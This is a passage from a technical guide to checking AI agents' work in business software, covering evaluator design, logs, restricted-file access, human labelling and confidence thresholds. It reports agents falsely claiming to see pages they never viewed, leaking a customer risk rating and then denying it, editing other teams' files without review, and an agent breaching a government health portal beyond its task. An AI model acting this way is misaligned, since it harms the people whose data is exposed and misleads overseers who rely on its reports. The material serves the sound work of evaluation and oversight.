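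VeriCUA enforces the limit in software, which allows its evaluator only a fixed list of read operations and rejects arguments that could contain other commands. It also compares fingerprints of the stored data taken before and after the checks. Reading the clipboard disturbs the screen, so that check runs last. On AndroidWorld, the evaluator works on a saved snapshot of the phone, so a later check can start from the same state.

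If there is no snapshot, the operator should give the evaluator its own account with read-only rights. *NorthCUA Technical Report* describes an evaluator that reuses the agent's browser session, including the open tabs. This is convenient, but the session has the agent's permissions. An open tab may also still show the unsaved date, whereas a fresh login shows what the portal has stored.

The evaluator should also record what it does. The NorthCUA system keeps a log of the evaluator's operations separate from evidence that predates the inspection, so that the evaluator's actions aren't blamed on the agent. *Verify by Doing* (2026), which has evaluators check agents' work in business applications, warns them not to attribute their own later queries to the agent. Its evaluator also compares the saved data with a copy from before the run, if one exists.

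### Records that other people change

Comparing the system before and after a run shows what changed, but not who changed it. Suppose that at 10:00 the agent moves Ms Okafor's booking to Thursday, as asked, and at 10:05 a colleague moves it to Friday. An evaluator that checks at 10:10 finds the wrong day and fails a good run. An evaluator can also pass a bad run if a colleague fixes the agent's mistake before the check.

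Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, built test environments in which records change while an agent works. In one, the agent approves insurance claims by this rule:

approved amount = the smaller of (claim − deductible) and the policy's current limit

For a claim of $1,200 with a deductible of $200 and a limit of $1,000, the correct payout is $1,000. If the limit drops to $800 before the agent approves the claim, the correct payout becomes $800, even if the agent saw the old limit a minute earlier. If the limit drops after the approval, the correct payout is still $1,000. The evaluator therefore has to judge the decision by the state of the system when the agent committed it, which may differ from both the state at the start of the run and the state the evaluator finds.

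Agents sometimes fail to recheck information that has changed. In a clinic-booking task where a session's location changed without notice, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 runs. A reminder to check the source again raised this to two, and showing the new location just before confirmation raised it to 15. In the insurance task, however, Opus 5 checked again on its own and got all ten right.

To score such runs, Kadu and colleagues log application events, what the agent received, what it did and what the application stored. They first check that the change happened when it should have, and leave a point unresolved if they can't settle it from the log. Damaged logs are still hard to detect. Of the 39 records that outsiders had helped to corrupt, their checks caught 25, while simple log checks caught four.

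Operators of ordinary business software can often get the same information from the application's change history, which lists who edited a record and when. The agent needs its own user account for this, or its edits will appear under the clerk's name. Running the evaluator as soon as the agent stops also leaves less time for others to change the record. If there is no change history and the final value doesn't match, the evaluator should abstain.

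### Time and cost

On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA used about 39,000 tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) and took 97 seconds per run. The generated script used 16,000 tokens and took 60 seconds. Restoring a snapshot added about 15 seconds. That is acceptable for a check in the background, but a user waiting for a withheld result would notice the delay.

VAGEN took an average of 17.4 steps to check a desktop run, compared with the 28.5 the agent took to do the task. It looked at fewer images than a judge that read the last 15 screenshots (11.9 against 14.1) but wrote about 50% more text. It agreed with the scripts more often when it worked from the easiest evidence to gather to the hardest (83.1%) than when it planned freely (80.8%).

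Inspecting the live system can use fewer tokens than studying the recording. On the 1,019 recorded runs that Sun and colleagues had labelled, VeriCUA used around 350,000 tokens per run, roughly nine times as many as on a live phone. It judged 87.2% of the recorded runs correctly, barely more than the 87.0% from a single call to the same model, though its lead was larger on the hard cases (70.4% against 57.0%). Where an operator can provide live access, a few direct reads of the system are probably a better use of money than a long search through screenshots.

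Checking also takes less time when a task repeats. VeriCUA spends about half its time writing the checks, and it can reuse them for the same task as long as the structure of the application's data doesn't change. For a daily job such as moving bookings, an engineer could review those checks once and keep them as ordinary code. *Evaluation*, a page in the documentation for Mozilla.ai's any-agent toolkit, describes evaluator agents as slower, more expensive and harder to set up than coded checks or LLM judges.

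## Checking whether a run reached a page it should not have

A database query can show that a booking has moved but not what the agent read while moving it, because reading a record usually doesn't change it. An evaluator that checks only the final state will therefore pass an agent that did the job correctly but opened a confidential file to do it.

Suppose the clerk asks the agent to move Ms Okafor's booking to Thursday and note her access needs. The booking doesn't mention any, but it gives the number of a complaint she made in March. The agent puts that number, 4471, into the address of the portal's complaints page, and the file opens. The agent reads that Ms Okafor had trouble with the stairs and adds "needs step-free access" to the booking. The booking now has the right day and the right note. But only managers may see complaint files, and this one also contains a compensation offer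 and remarks about a member of staff. The offer and the remarks are now in the agent's context and in the recording.

The agent may have reached the complaints page because it works through a service account with wider rights than the clerk's. Security specialists call this a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority for somebody who lacks it. Or the portal may hide the page from clerks without checking who requests it, so anyone with the address can open it. Either way, the evaluator has to compare what the agent opened with what the clerk was allowed to see, because a comparison with the service account's rights would find nothing wrong.

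### Tasks that stray and requests to refuse

Moving the booking was a legitimate task, but the agent opened a restricted record while doing it. The rubric can keep its ordinary end states and list opening a restricted record as a forbidden effect. The run then fails, but the booking should stay where the agent moved it.

If the clerk instead asks for a summary of what the managers concluded about the complaint, the agent has no proper way to provide it. It should refuse, leave the file closed and say which manager to ask. A rubric written from the instruction alone would wrongly require a summary and pass the agent for producing one. Before anyone writes the criteria, a coded check should look up whether the user may see what the instruction asks for.

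An agent that tries to open the file, meets an error and gives up has not refused to open it. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents in Realistic Scenarios* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this in its scoring. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea tested three unnamed agents on 12 office tasks, with separate criteria for correctness and safe data handling. If an agent never reached the step that a safety criterion covered, the judge marked the criterion "NA" and left it out of the safety score. The institutes also report how often this happened, because an agent that breaks down early can otherwise look careful. In one set of runs, 19.1% of an agent's safety criteria went untested.

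In one task, a customer with a late laptop order pressed the agent for the supplier's identity and prices, which it had to refuse to give. In Singapore's runs, two of the agents met every correctness criterion, but none of their runs was fully safe. The third agent met every safety criterion and scored only 3.3 points lower on correctness. A single combined score would have hidden most of the difference between the agents.

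### What the evaluator needs to see

To judge what happened with complaint 4471, the evaluator needs:

- the clerk's permissions at the moment the agent opened the file, which may differ from the clerk's permissions now
- the addresses and record numbers that the browser requested, including requests it made in the background
- the server's responses and its access log, which show which account asked for which record and what the server returned
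- the contents of the screen, which show what the agent could read

It also needs the text of any message, note or file the agent produced, to find out whether the content went any further.

The address is the easiest of these to collect, but it is weak evidence on its own. The recording may show a request for complaint 4471 even though the server redirected the browser to a login page and never sent the file. A harmless-looking link such as "latest document" can also redirect to a restricted record.

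The server's status code doesn't always show whether the agent gained access either. A server that refuses a request should return 403, meaning "forbidden", but some applications return 200, the code for success, with a page saying that the user has no access. A coded check that reads only the address and the status code would wrongly report that the agent had opened the file.

Many portals load different records into the same page without changing the address. The address bar might show the customer list throughout the run while the agent opens a complaint in a side panel. The record number then appears only in a background request, so the operator has to keep the browser's network log as well as the addresses. A browser may also fetch a linked page in advance. The access log then shows that the server sent the page, but the agent may never have seen it.

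The agent's own account can't fill these gaps. In a flight-booking run that Baek and colleagues describe, the agent clicked Pay and skipped the snapshot that would have shown it the next page. It then wrote that it could see a message confirming the payment. After another click, it claimed to see the reservation details, although the browser still showed the payment page. It went on to enter both flights in a calendar as confirmed. An agent that reports pages it never saw could also leave out a page it did open.

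The evaluator should test the restriction by looking up the clerk's role in the portal's permission settings, which is safer than opening the file. Opening it would show only whether the evaluator's own account has access, and would disclose the file a second time.

### Five endings

The same attempt to reach the complaint file can end in several ways:

| What happened | Verdict on access | Response |
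|---|---|---|
| The server refused and the agent stopped | Pass | Tell the clerk what is missing and who can supply it |
| The server refused and the agent tried another route | Fail, even if the other route failed too | Send the run to a person; close the route if it worked |
| The agent opened the file but did not use it | Fail | Correct the permission; restrict who can see the recording |
| The agent opened the file and used it | Fail, and more serious | Hold anything unsent; trace where the content went; tell the managers |
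| The agent opened the file under a permission granted shortly before | Pass if an entitled person granted it for this task before the file was opened; fail if not; abstain if the records don't show | Confirm with whoever granted it |

After a refusal, the agent should still look for the information in ways that are allowed. It could ask the clerk or look through earlier bookings that the clerk is allowed to see, and neither counts as another route as the table uses the term. It should not try to get the same restricted content without approval, for example by trying a different address for the file, reading a preview in the search results or logging in as somebody else.

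The evaluator can establish that nothing from the complaint file appears in the agent's messages or edits, but not that the file had no influence on what the agent did next. The recording also discloses the file, since an LLM judge and then a reviewer may see it in the screenshots. A coded check of the record numbers should therefore run first, and only a reviewer with a manager's access should open the screenshots it flags.

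If a permission is recent, the evaluator has to check whether it was granted before the agent opened the file. If a manager extended the clerk's rights only afterward, the current settings will make the access look authorized when it was not. The evaluator also has to check who made the change, because an agent with administrative rights could have granted the permission itself.

### What a coded check can settle

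Software can decide most of the cases in this table if the portal keeps good logs. It can compare each record number in the access log with the clerk's permissions at that time, detect a refusal followed by no further requests, and determine whether a permission was granted before or after a file was opened. It can also search outgoing messages for exact strings such as a password or a card number.

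A judge has to handle questions of meaning, such as whether a page that returned a success code showed a refusal, whether a second search was for the same restricted content, and whether a note to the customer paraphrases something from the file. It may also have to interpret a request that names no record, like "find out what the managers think of her".

Judges have done badly when asked a general question about side effects. In the 2025 benchmark of web-agent runs, Lù and colleagues asked a judge on GPT-4o mini, a small model, whether the agent had taken "unnecessary actions that could lead to unintended side effects". Its warnings were right 6.5% to 7.2% of the time. It caught 76.4% of the real cases without a view of the last page, and 31.9% with a screenshot.

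The published rates are consistent with 72 of the 1,106 test runs having side effects, or 6.5%. The judge's precision was so low that a run it flagged was hardly more likely to have a side effect than one picked at random. The version that caught most of the cases did so by flagging around 760 runs, more than two-thirds of the total. Although the model is now old and the judge saw at most the last page, when a side effect can happen anywhere in a run, the results are still a good reason not to rely on one general question about side effects.

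Baek and colleagues' 2026 evaluation uses narrower criteria, such as whether an email disclosed any API keys (the secret codes that programs use to log in to a service) rather than whether it disclosed "sensitive information". The judge reads the whole recording and checks the text that the agent passed to the email tool. This approach caught an agent that told a new employee it had attached the staff handbook when the email had no attachment. The institutes had people review a tenth of the recordings, and the reviewers still found gaps in how the judge interpreted the criteria.

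In one refund task, the agent was allowed to read a customer's internal risk rating but not to reveal it. It wrote in its reasoning that it must not share the rating, sent the customer a message that contained it, and then reported that it had revealed nothing. The outgoing text therefore matters more than the agent's reasoning. A check of which records the agent opened would have missed the failure, because the agent had permission to read the rating, so the evaluator needs a separate criterion for who may receive the information.

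### When one agent does another a favour

An agent that is refused access to a file can also get its contents from another agent. The clerk's agent could ask a manager's agent what the complaint says. The manager's agent is allowed to read the file, so it could paste in the answer, and both agents' access logs would look normal.

Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, tested something close to this with edits to shared files. Two agents worked on separate tasks in one code repository, with no shared reward and no instruction to help each other. Each could change only the files it owned and had to ask a reviewer, a scripted program, for any other change. The requesting agent's tasks needed changes to the other agent's files. In FavorBench, a benchmark built for the study, the reviewer answered during the first two tasks of a series and was unavailable for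 the next ten.

With the reviewer gone, the file's owner often made the change itself. Choudhury and colleagues call this a favour. It occurred at least once in 58.8% of the FavorBench series and in 95% of those in a second benchmark built from real repositories. The agents ran on current models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic. About half of the FavorBench favours were volunteered, meaning the owner saw a request addressed to the reviewer and acted on it without being asked.

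In some tasks, the obvious change would break a service belonging to an absent team, although a safe alternative existed. Of the favours completed on those tasks, 43.7% damaged the other team's work. The rate depended heavily on the model. It was at most 1.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 but reached 75.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash in one condition.

The study made favours likely by design. The requesting agent could almost never finish without the other's help, and no reviewer came back for ten tasks in a row. Favours would probably be less common in an office where somebody answers requests within the hour. But an evaluator that judges each agent's run against that agent's own permissions would miss every favour, because no agent exceeded its permissions.

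A better check, based on the paper's definition of a favour, is whether an edit changed any file that the agent's own task did not require. If it did, the edit is out of scope. Software can check this after the run if somebody has listed the files each task requires. An out-of-scope edit is not necessarily a favour, nor necessarily harmful, so the evaluator also needs the messages between the agents to see whom the edit helped.

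Choudhury and colleagues established harm without relying on a judge's opinion. They reversed only the favour and reran the absent team's tests. If the failing tests now passed, the favour had caused the damage. An operator can use this method wherever tests and a copy of the system are available, but the method can't detect that somebody has read a file.

They also tried several remedies, using only the GPT agents. By default, the agents did favours on 86% of tasks. Telling them to send requests only to the reviewer reduced this only to 61%, because owners kept volunteering. Telling them to edit only what their own task required reduced it to zero, and the owners still completed all their tasks. In a separate test, feedback that identified which earlier edits had broken another team's tests cut the share of harmful favours from 43.9% to 20.7%, but agents did favours on more tasks, up from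 77.5% to 87%. Telling agents what a check found after a run can evidently make them more careful next time without making them respect the review process.

### The Medicare portal

The best-documented case of an agent reaching files on a government website comes from Australia. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then retrieved both public and non-public data from a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. This happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June 2026 in eastern Australia (18 June in the United States).

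OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI notified the government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an address meant for public tip-offs. The agency that runs the portal noticed the email about a day and a half later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also said the investigation would examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach.

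According to OpenAI's email, which Information Age quotes, the agent discovered that the server would run commands sent through the portal's public reporting page without a login. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, got a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or passwords. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* cites officials who said that the agent also used three other government websites, but only for public information it was authorised to see.

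Accounts differ on whether the agent broke in. Albanese said it had found a way around blocks that repeatedly stopped its requests. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reports that in archived versions of the site, the portal's own code directed visitors to an endpoint (an address where a server accepts requests) that required no login. The agent may therefore have followed the site's own directions. By 25 September, neither side had released the agent's activity logs.

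An open endpoint would explain how the agent got in without a password, but not why an agent researching medical spending read program files and created one of its own. By OpenAI's description, the agent went well beyond its task even if the endpoint was open. If Albanese's account is also right, the run belongs in the second row of the table as well as among those that opened restricted files.

A coded check could have flagged such a run soon after it ended by looking for a series of refusals from one organisation's servers followed by a success. This check needs so little computation that a company can apply it to every run, even when it has billions of them. It would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident, but not the 29 days between that record and the email. By November, the government had responded by planning a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties",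 according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

### Why the server has to refuse

Once a clerk has read a complaint file, the disclosure can't be undone the way a change to a booking can, even if an evaluator reports within a minute that the file was opened and a manager deletes the screenshots. Access is therefore one of the things that must be checked before the run ends.

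Telling the agent to stay away from the file is a weak substitute. Diacono writes that instructions such as "please don't click on this" do not work, and Asteroid enforces its limits in the code that controls the browser. That code can block a button, such as the one that submits an insurance quote, or confine the agent to approved addresses. These rules are useful where the operator can't change the website. But a rule that approves every address on the company's domain would let the agent open complaint 4471. Rules based on addresses also have the same weaknesses as an evaluator that reads only addresses.

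The server is better placed to check access because each request identifies the account and the record, whatever address or link the agent used. It should check the account's rights on every request, including the background requests that fill a side panel. The agent should also run with the clerk's rights or narrower ones, since a server can't protect the managers' files from a service account that is allowed to read them.

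In Choudhury and colleagues' tests, the platform's server checks blocked every attempt to edit a file that the agent didn't own, but they didn't stop the favours, because the owner was entitled to make the change. Where several agents share a system, operators can limit each agent's rights to what its current task needs, so that the manager's agent could not open complaint 4471 while working on something else.

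Even when the server enforces access, the evaluator can find an agent that kept looking for a way in after a refusal, which the server may record only as a few failed requests. It can also find pages that the server should have protected but didn't. If the log shows that a clerk's agent opened complaint 4471, other clerks can probably open it too, and the portal's owner needs to hear about it the same day.

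## Testing the evaluator against human judgement

Before relying on an evaluator to catch failures such as an unsaved booking or an opened complaint file, an operator needs to know how often it misjudges such runs. Published error rates are a weak substitute because they come from other agents, websites and rubrics. The operator has to collect runs from its own workflow, have people establish what happened in each one, and compare their findings with the evaluator's verdicts.

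### Collecting and labelling the runs

One workable procedure is:

1. Draw runs at random from the workflow, ignoring the evaluator's verdicts. Save what the labellers will need, including the booking as the portal stored it when the agent stopped.
2. Give two people the rubric and let them practise on a few runs.
3. Have both of them label every run as a success, a failure or impossible to tell, without seeing the verdict or each other's labels.
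4. Settle disagreements by discussion or with a third person, and record how many there were.
5. Set aside the most recent runs for the final test. Use the others to adjust the evaluator's prompts, rubric and thresholds.
6. Run the evaluator several times on the runs set aside, and report missed failures and false alarms for each type of task.

The labellers need to see at least as much evidence as the evaluator does. A person who sees only the screenshots of the unsaved booking may label the run a success, and an evaluator that checked the portal would then appear to have raised a false alarm.

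Human raters should also label the outcome, not how well the agent seemed to do. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people rate 150 simulated customer-service conversations for satisfaction, then compared the ratings with the benchmark's own checks, which mostly read the database. Of the conversations that people rated satisfactory, 57.5% had failed those checks, nearly the same as the failure rate for the whole sample (57.3%). Two LLM judges closely reproduced the human ratings. An evaluator tested against such ratings could therefore agree with people very well and still be useless for finding failures.

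Training reviewers takes some time. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), three experienced data scientists reviewed the errors that LLM judges had flagged in agent runs. They first studied guidelines, practised on sample runs and discussed the results. All three then labelled the same 15 runs, which showed how well they agreed, before dividing up the rest. Reviewing a customer-service run took about 20 minutes, and a coding run about 30.

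Even the two trained annotators who labelled Rosset and colleagues' second set initially disagreed on the outcomes of 22 of the 106 runs. If most disagreements concern one criterion, the operator should rewrite it and have the affected runs labelled again. Baek and colleagues reduced such ambiguity by giving each task 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria. Runs that stay unclear after discussion need their own row in the results, because forcing them into success or failure would make the error rates look more exact than they are.

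In *SkillForge*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a judge for Alibaba Cloud's support agents in much the same way. Two experts independently labelled a sample of replies, and the judge agreed with their consensus more than 90% of the time. But that figure doesn't show which kind of error the judge makes. To test improvements to the agents, the team sorted the support tickets by date and held out the latest quarter. The same split suits an evaluator, because it will always judge runs newer than those its developers tuned it on.

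Reporting the miss rate by task type matters because an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose an evaluator misses 8 of 100 failed runs. If 80 of the failures were booking changes and it missed 2 of them, its miss rate for booking changes is 2.5%. The other 20 were address corrections, and it missed 6 of them, or 30%. The operator could rely on the evaluator to catch failed booking changes but not failed address corrections.

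### How little a small test proves

If the evaluator misses 8 of 100 failed runs, its measured miss rate is 8%, but the true rate could plausibly be about 4% to 15% (a 95% confidence interval). If it missed 32 of 400, the range would narrow to about 5.5% to 11%, since four times the labelling roughly halves the uncertainty. For the address corrections in the example, where it missed 6 of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 54%.

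Failed runs are usually scarce. If the agent fails 10% of the time, people have to label about 1,000 random runs to find 100 failures. At 20 minutes a run, having two people label every run would take around 670 hours in total. An operator can save time by drawing more runs from task types that often fail, or by creating failures. *AgentHorizon* created them by pairing recordings with slightly different instructions, but artificial failures may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

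Adding failures to the sample changes precision and kappa, but the two error rates stay valid as long as the added runs resemble real failures. The operator has to look for failures among the runs that the evaluator passed as well as those it flagged, because every failure it missed is among the runs it passed.

The evaluator's own inconsistency adds to the uncertainty. When Rosset and colleagues ran their verifier three times on the second set, its false-alarm rate had a standard deviation of seven percentage points. With that much variation, a single run could make an evaluator look much better than it is.

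### Labels made after seeing the verdict

The annotators on that second set judged each run twice. The first time, they saw the task, the recording and the verifier's unscored rubric, but not its verdict. They then saw the verdict and the reasoning behind it, and said whether they agreed.

After seeing the verifier's verdict, the annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome judgements. Of the 34 changes, 31 were from success to failure, and only one went against the verdict. Kappa between the verifier and the annotators rose from 0.39 to 0.63. The false-alarm rate fell from 62% to 35%, while the missed-failure rate changed little, from 5% to 4%. These rates imply that the annotators counted about 30 of the 106 runs as successes before they saw the verdict and about 17 afterwards.

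Rosset and colleagues take the changes as evidence that the verifier finds failures that people miss, and in some cases it clearly did. One annotator had given an agent credit for listing the services at a UPS location because they sounded like normal UPS services. The annotator then rechecked and found that no screenshot showed them. In another run, the agent selected weekly cleaning on one website but recommended a cleaner from a different source, and nothing showed that this cleaner offered weekly visits.

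However, the revised labels are not an independent test of the verifier. A persuasive explanation can lead an annotator to change a correct label as well as a wrong one, and an annotator who is unsure or tired has a reason to go along with it. The researchers didn't show annotators deliberately wrong verdicts to see how many would follow them, so we can't tell whether annotators were correcting their mistakes or deferring to the verifier. When an annotator and the verifier had both overlooked a failure, seeing the verdict would only have confirmed the mistake.

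An operator can still use the evaluator to find labelling errors, but the blind labels should remain the basis for the error rates. When a label and a verdict differ, a third person can decide between them by reading both explanations without knowing which came from the evaluator. This person should also review some runs on which the two agreed, because correcting only the labels that differ from the verdict can only raise the agreement. The operator should report the error rates before and after these corrections.

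### One day of 1,000 runs

Error rates are easier to compare as numbers of runs per day. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs in a day, of which 900 succeed and 100 fail. The table applies the rates that Rosset and colleagues measured on their second set. The first and last rows use the labels that annotators gave after seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict.

| Evaluator and labels | Missed failures / false alarms | Runs flagged | Real failures among them | Failures that pass |
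|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier, labels after the verdict | 8% / 31% | 371 | 92 | 8 |
| Universal Verifier, blind labels | 5% / 62% | 653 | 95 | 5 |
| WebJudge on o4-mini, labels after the verdict | 40% / 12% | 168 | 60 | 40 |

In the first row, the verifier catches 92 of the 100 failures but also flags 279 (31%) of the 900 good runs, so only about a quarter of its 371 flags are real failures. Going by the blind labels, the same verifier would flag nearly two-thirds of the day's runs. Whether an operator considers it usable could therefore depend on which labels are used.

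Reviewers would read 203 fewer runs with WebJudge than with the Universal Verifier, but 32 more failures would go undetected. The Universal Verifier therefore requires about six extra reviews for each extra failure it catches. If a review takes five minutes, that is roughly half an hour per extra failure, which is worth spending to catch a payment to the wrong account but probably not to catch a typing error in an internal note.

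This calculation assumes that the verifier's error rates on the test set also hold for the operator's runs. That is doubtful, because the small agent in the test failed more than 80% of the time. An agent that fails only one run in ten probably makes subtler mistakes, so the verifier would miss a larger share of failures, though the agent's good runs may be easier to recognise. The test also included so few good runs that the measured false-alarm rate of 31% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 10% to 56%, or about 90 to 500 false alarms a day.

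### Checking runs that passed

Reading only flagged runs can reveal an evaluator's false alarms but not the failures it missed. To save effort, reviewers in Pisupati and colleagues' study read only runs in which a judge had flagged at least one error. They agreed with the strongest judge about where an error was in roughly 88% of cases and with its explanation in about 65%, but the study couldn't show how many errors the judges had overlooked.

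The remedy is for people to review a random sample of the passes as well. On the day in the first row, 8 of the 629 runs that pass are failures, so a sample of 80 would contain about one, and around a third of such samples would contain none. If reviewers found exactly one, the day's passes could plausibly include anywhere from almost no failures to about 43. A sample of the same size from WebJudge's passes would contain about four failures, so reviewers would detect a lenient evaluator sooner.

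One day's sample is therefore too small to give a usable estimate, but the operator can combine samples from several days. Over 25 days like this one, reviewers would check 2,000 passes and find about 25 failures, enough to estimate that the evaluator passes between 5 and 12 failed runs each day. A clerk who only has to compare a saved booking with the request may need a minute per review. At 20 minutes each, a day's 80 reviews would take one person more than three working days, which few operators would pay for. Where reviews are slow, the operator can check fewer passes a day and wait longer for a usable estimate.

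The sample must be random within each type of task. An operator can sample more payments than drafts if they then weight each type by its real share of the work when calculating the overall rate. Customer complaints also reveal missed failures, but only those that somebody noticed.

### When the agent, the model or the website changes

Measured error rates apply only to the evaluator, agent and website tested, and any of these can change. On Rosset and colleagues' first set, replacing GPT-5.2 with the newer GPT-5.4 raised their verifier's missed failures from 0% to 7% and lowered its false alarms from 28% to 21%. The difference in missed failures comes from only four runs, but an operator who upgrades the model can't assume the evaluator will become stricter.

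If only the evaluator has changed, the operator can test it on the old labelled runs. An evaluator that inspects the live system also needs saved snapshots of that system. If the agent or the website has changed, people have to label new runs, because the old ones are no longer a fair test. A new agent makes different mistakes, and a redesigned portal might move the confirmation to a page that the evaluator never opens or rename the field that a coded check reads.

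Between tests, the operator can watch the share of runs that pass. If the error rates have stayed the same, that share also gives an estimate of how often the agent succeeds:

share of good runs = (share passed − missed-failure rate) ÷ (1 − missed-failure rate − false-alarm rate)

For the first row of the table, this is (0.629 − 0.08) ÷ (1 − 0.08 − 0.31), or 90%. If the agent's real success rate fell from 90% to 70%, the share of passes would fall only from 63% to 51%. Bodhwani and colleagues saw a similar effect when they deliberately weakened an agent. Its success rate dropped from 66% to 5%, but the judge's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, dropped only from 0.54 to 0.21.

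A fall in passes also doesn't show whether the agent has got worse or the evaluator has started rejecting good runs. An operator can't rely on a correction made for other agents, since Bodhwani and colleagues found that recalibrating the judge on some agents did not transfer to others. A coded check of whether each conversation had run to its end is a useful, free warning. When runs had been cut short, it separated broken agents from working ones better than the judge did.

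Small changes in the agent are harder to detect. The judge in that study ranked 25 versions of agents in nearly the same order as the benchmark's own checks did. But for pairs whose success rates differed by less than ten percentage points, it ranked the worse agent higher 31% of the time. A team choosing between two similar versions should therefore have people label runs from both.

Bodhwani and colleagues recommend repeating the full test when the configuration changes, not on a fixed schedule. This works for a team that controls every component, but an operator whose agent works in another company's portal may learn of a redesign only afterward. That operator should keep sampling passes regularly, even when nothing seems to have changed.

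### Evaluators from the same model family

The 2024 WebVoyager results suggested that models rate their own runs too highly. An evaluator built on a model related to the agent's may also misread the same things the agent misread. Most later evidence is about inflated ratings, and much of it comes from written answers rather than agent runs.

In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), two reasoning models preferred their own answers more often than reference judgements justified, so longer reasoning does not remove the bias. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), which is closer to agent work, four models judged how service agents handled complaints. Each judge favoured its own family the most, although the effect was much smaller for GPT-5 than for the others. Bodhwani and colleagues put the same-family advantage at 0.75 points on a seven-point scale, but it did not change the ranking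 of the agents.

A judge can also prefer work from its own model family because that work is better. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the preferences of human labellers and of unrelated judges, and still finds a bias for most pairs of judge and related model. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) makes a similar correction and finds no measurable family preference for any of three model families. The bias therefore appears to be common but not universal. Choosing a judge from a different developer may not avoid it, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models that behave like them.

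These studies measure scores and preferences. They don't show how many more of an agent's failures a same-family evaluator would miss, which is what an operator needs to know. Evaluators can also make the same errors because they look at the same evidence. In one of *VeriCUA*'s desktop recordings, all the judges in the comparison passed the run because the finished export looked right, but an earlier preview showed the text at the top when it should have been centred. Another judge that looked only at the export would probably not have helped.

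An operator can measure shared errors by running two evaluators on the same labelled failures. Suppose each misses 8 out of 100. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect both to miss the same run less than once (0.08 × 0.08 × 100 = 0.64). If both miss the same five runs, the second evaluator adds much less protection than it would if the errors were unrelated. A model from another family is a sensible default for the second evaluator when the cost is similar, but the overlap measured on real runs is a better guide than who developed the model.

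### Confidence thresholds

Some evaluators give a confidence score with each verdict, so an operator can accept the confident verdicts and refer the rest to a person. Choosing the confidence threshold is difficult. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) developed a method for choosing it with a statistical guarantee, but they tested it on judges that choose the better of two texts, not on agent runs.

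The operator first chooses a tolerated rate of disagreement with people, α, and an accepted risk that the method fails, δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the threshold λ then satisfies:

P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

The method finds the threshold λ using a calibration set of cases that people have labelled. It starts with a very high value, such as 0.999, and counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases above it. From this count, it calculates an upper limit for the true disagreement rate, allowing for the small sample. It then lowers λ step by step and keeps the last value before the limit exceeds α.

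Suppose α and δ are both 10%, and 200 calibration cases lie above some threshold. If the judge disagrees with people on 12 of them (6%), the upper limit is just under 9% and the threshold is acceptable. If it disagrees on 16 (8%), the limit is about 11% and the threshold is too low, even though the observed rate is below the target.

Jung and colleagues measure a judge model's confidence by prompting it several times, each time with a few examples of one person's preferences, and checking how much its answers agree. They don't rely on the confidence the model states because models tend to be overconfident. A cheap model judges each case first, and a stronger one takes over if the cheap model isn't confident enough.

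With 500 calibration cases and a target of 90% agreement with human judgement on summaries, the system judged 55.7% of cases and left the rest undecided. It reached the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random trials, consistent with δ = 10%, which allows it to miss the target in up to 10% of trials. Accepting every verdict in which GPT-4 was at least 90% confident reached the target in 42% of trials. On chatbot answers, with a target of 85%, the system judged 63.2% of cases.

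The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases come from the same distribution as the live ones. Jung and colleagues calibrated the method on answers from some chatbots and tested it on answers from others, a mild violation of this assumption, and it still met its target more than 90% of the time. A redesigned portal or a new type of task could be a much larger change.

The method also assumes that the judge disagrees with people less often as its confidence rises. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) showed that this did not always hold with GPT-4 as the judge, even with Jung and colleagues' own confidence score. They trained a separate model to rank cases by how likely the judge is to agree with people, and met the target more often. Before using a threshold, an operator should check on labelled runs that the most confident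 verdicts are the most accurate.

A more basic problem for checking agents is that the guarantee doesn't distinguish between passing a failed run and failing a successful one. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, an evaluator that confidently passes every run would meet a 90% agreement target while missing every failure.

The operator can instead apply the method only to passes, to limit the share of failures among the runs that the evaluator passes with high confidence. To show with 90% confidence that no more than 1% of these passes are failures, people would have to label 230 of them and find no failures. For a limit of 2%, they would have to label about 115.

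## Sending failed and doubtful runs to a person

After deciding which verdicts to accept automatically, an operator has to decide where to send every other run, who is responsible for it and when it must be dealt with. If the agent moved Ms Okafor's booking but left out the note about step-free access, the clerk can add the note in a few seconds. If it moved another customer's booking by mistake, someone has to restore that booking and perhaps phone the customer.

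### A route for each result

The table gives one possible set of rules for the booking agent. "Hold" works only if the operator withholds results until the evaluator has finished. If a result has already gone out, whoever receives the run must also warn the people who may have relied on that result.

| Result | Release or hold | Next step | Who receives it, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Release | None, unless the run is in the random sample | For sampled runs, a reviewer within days |
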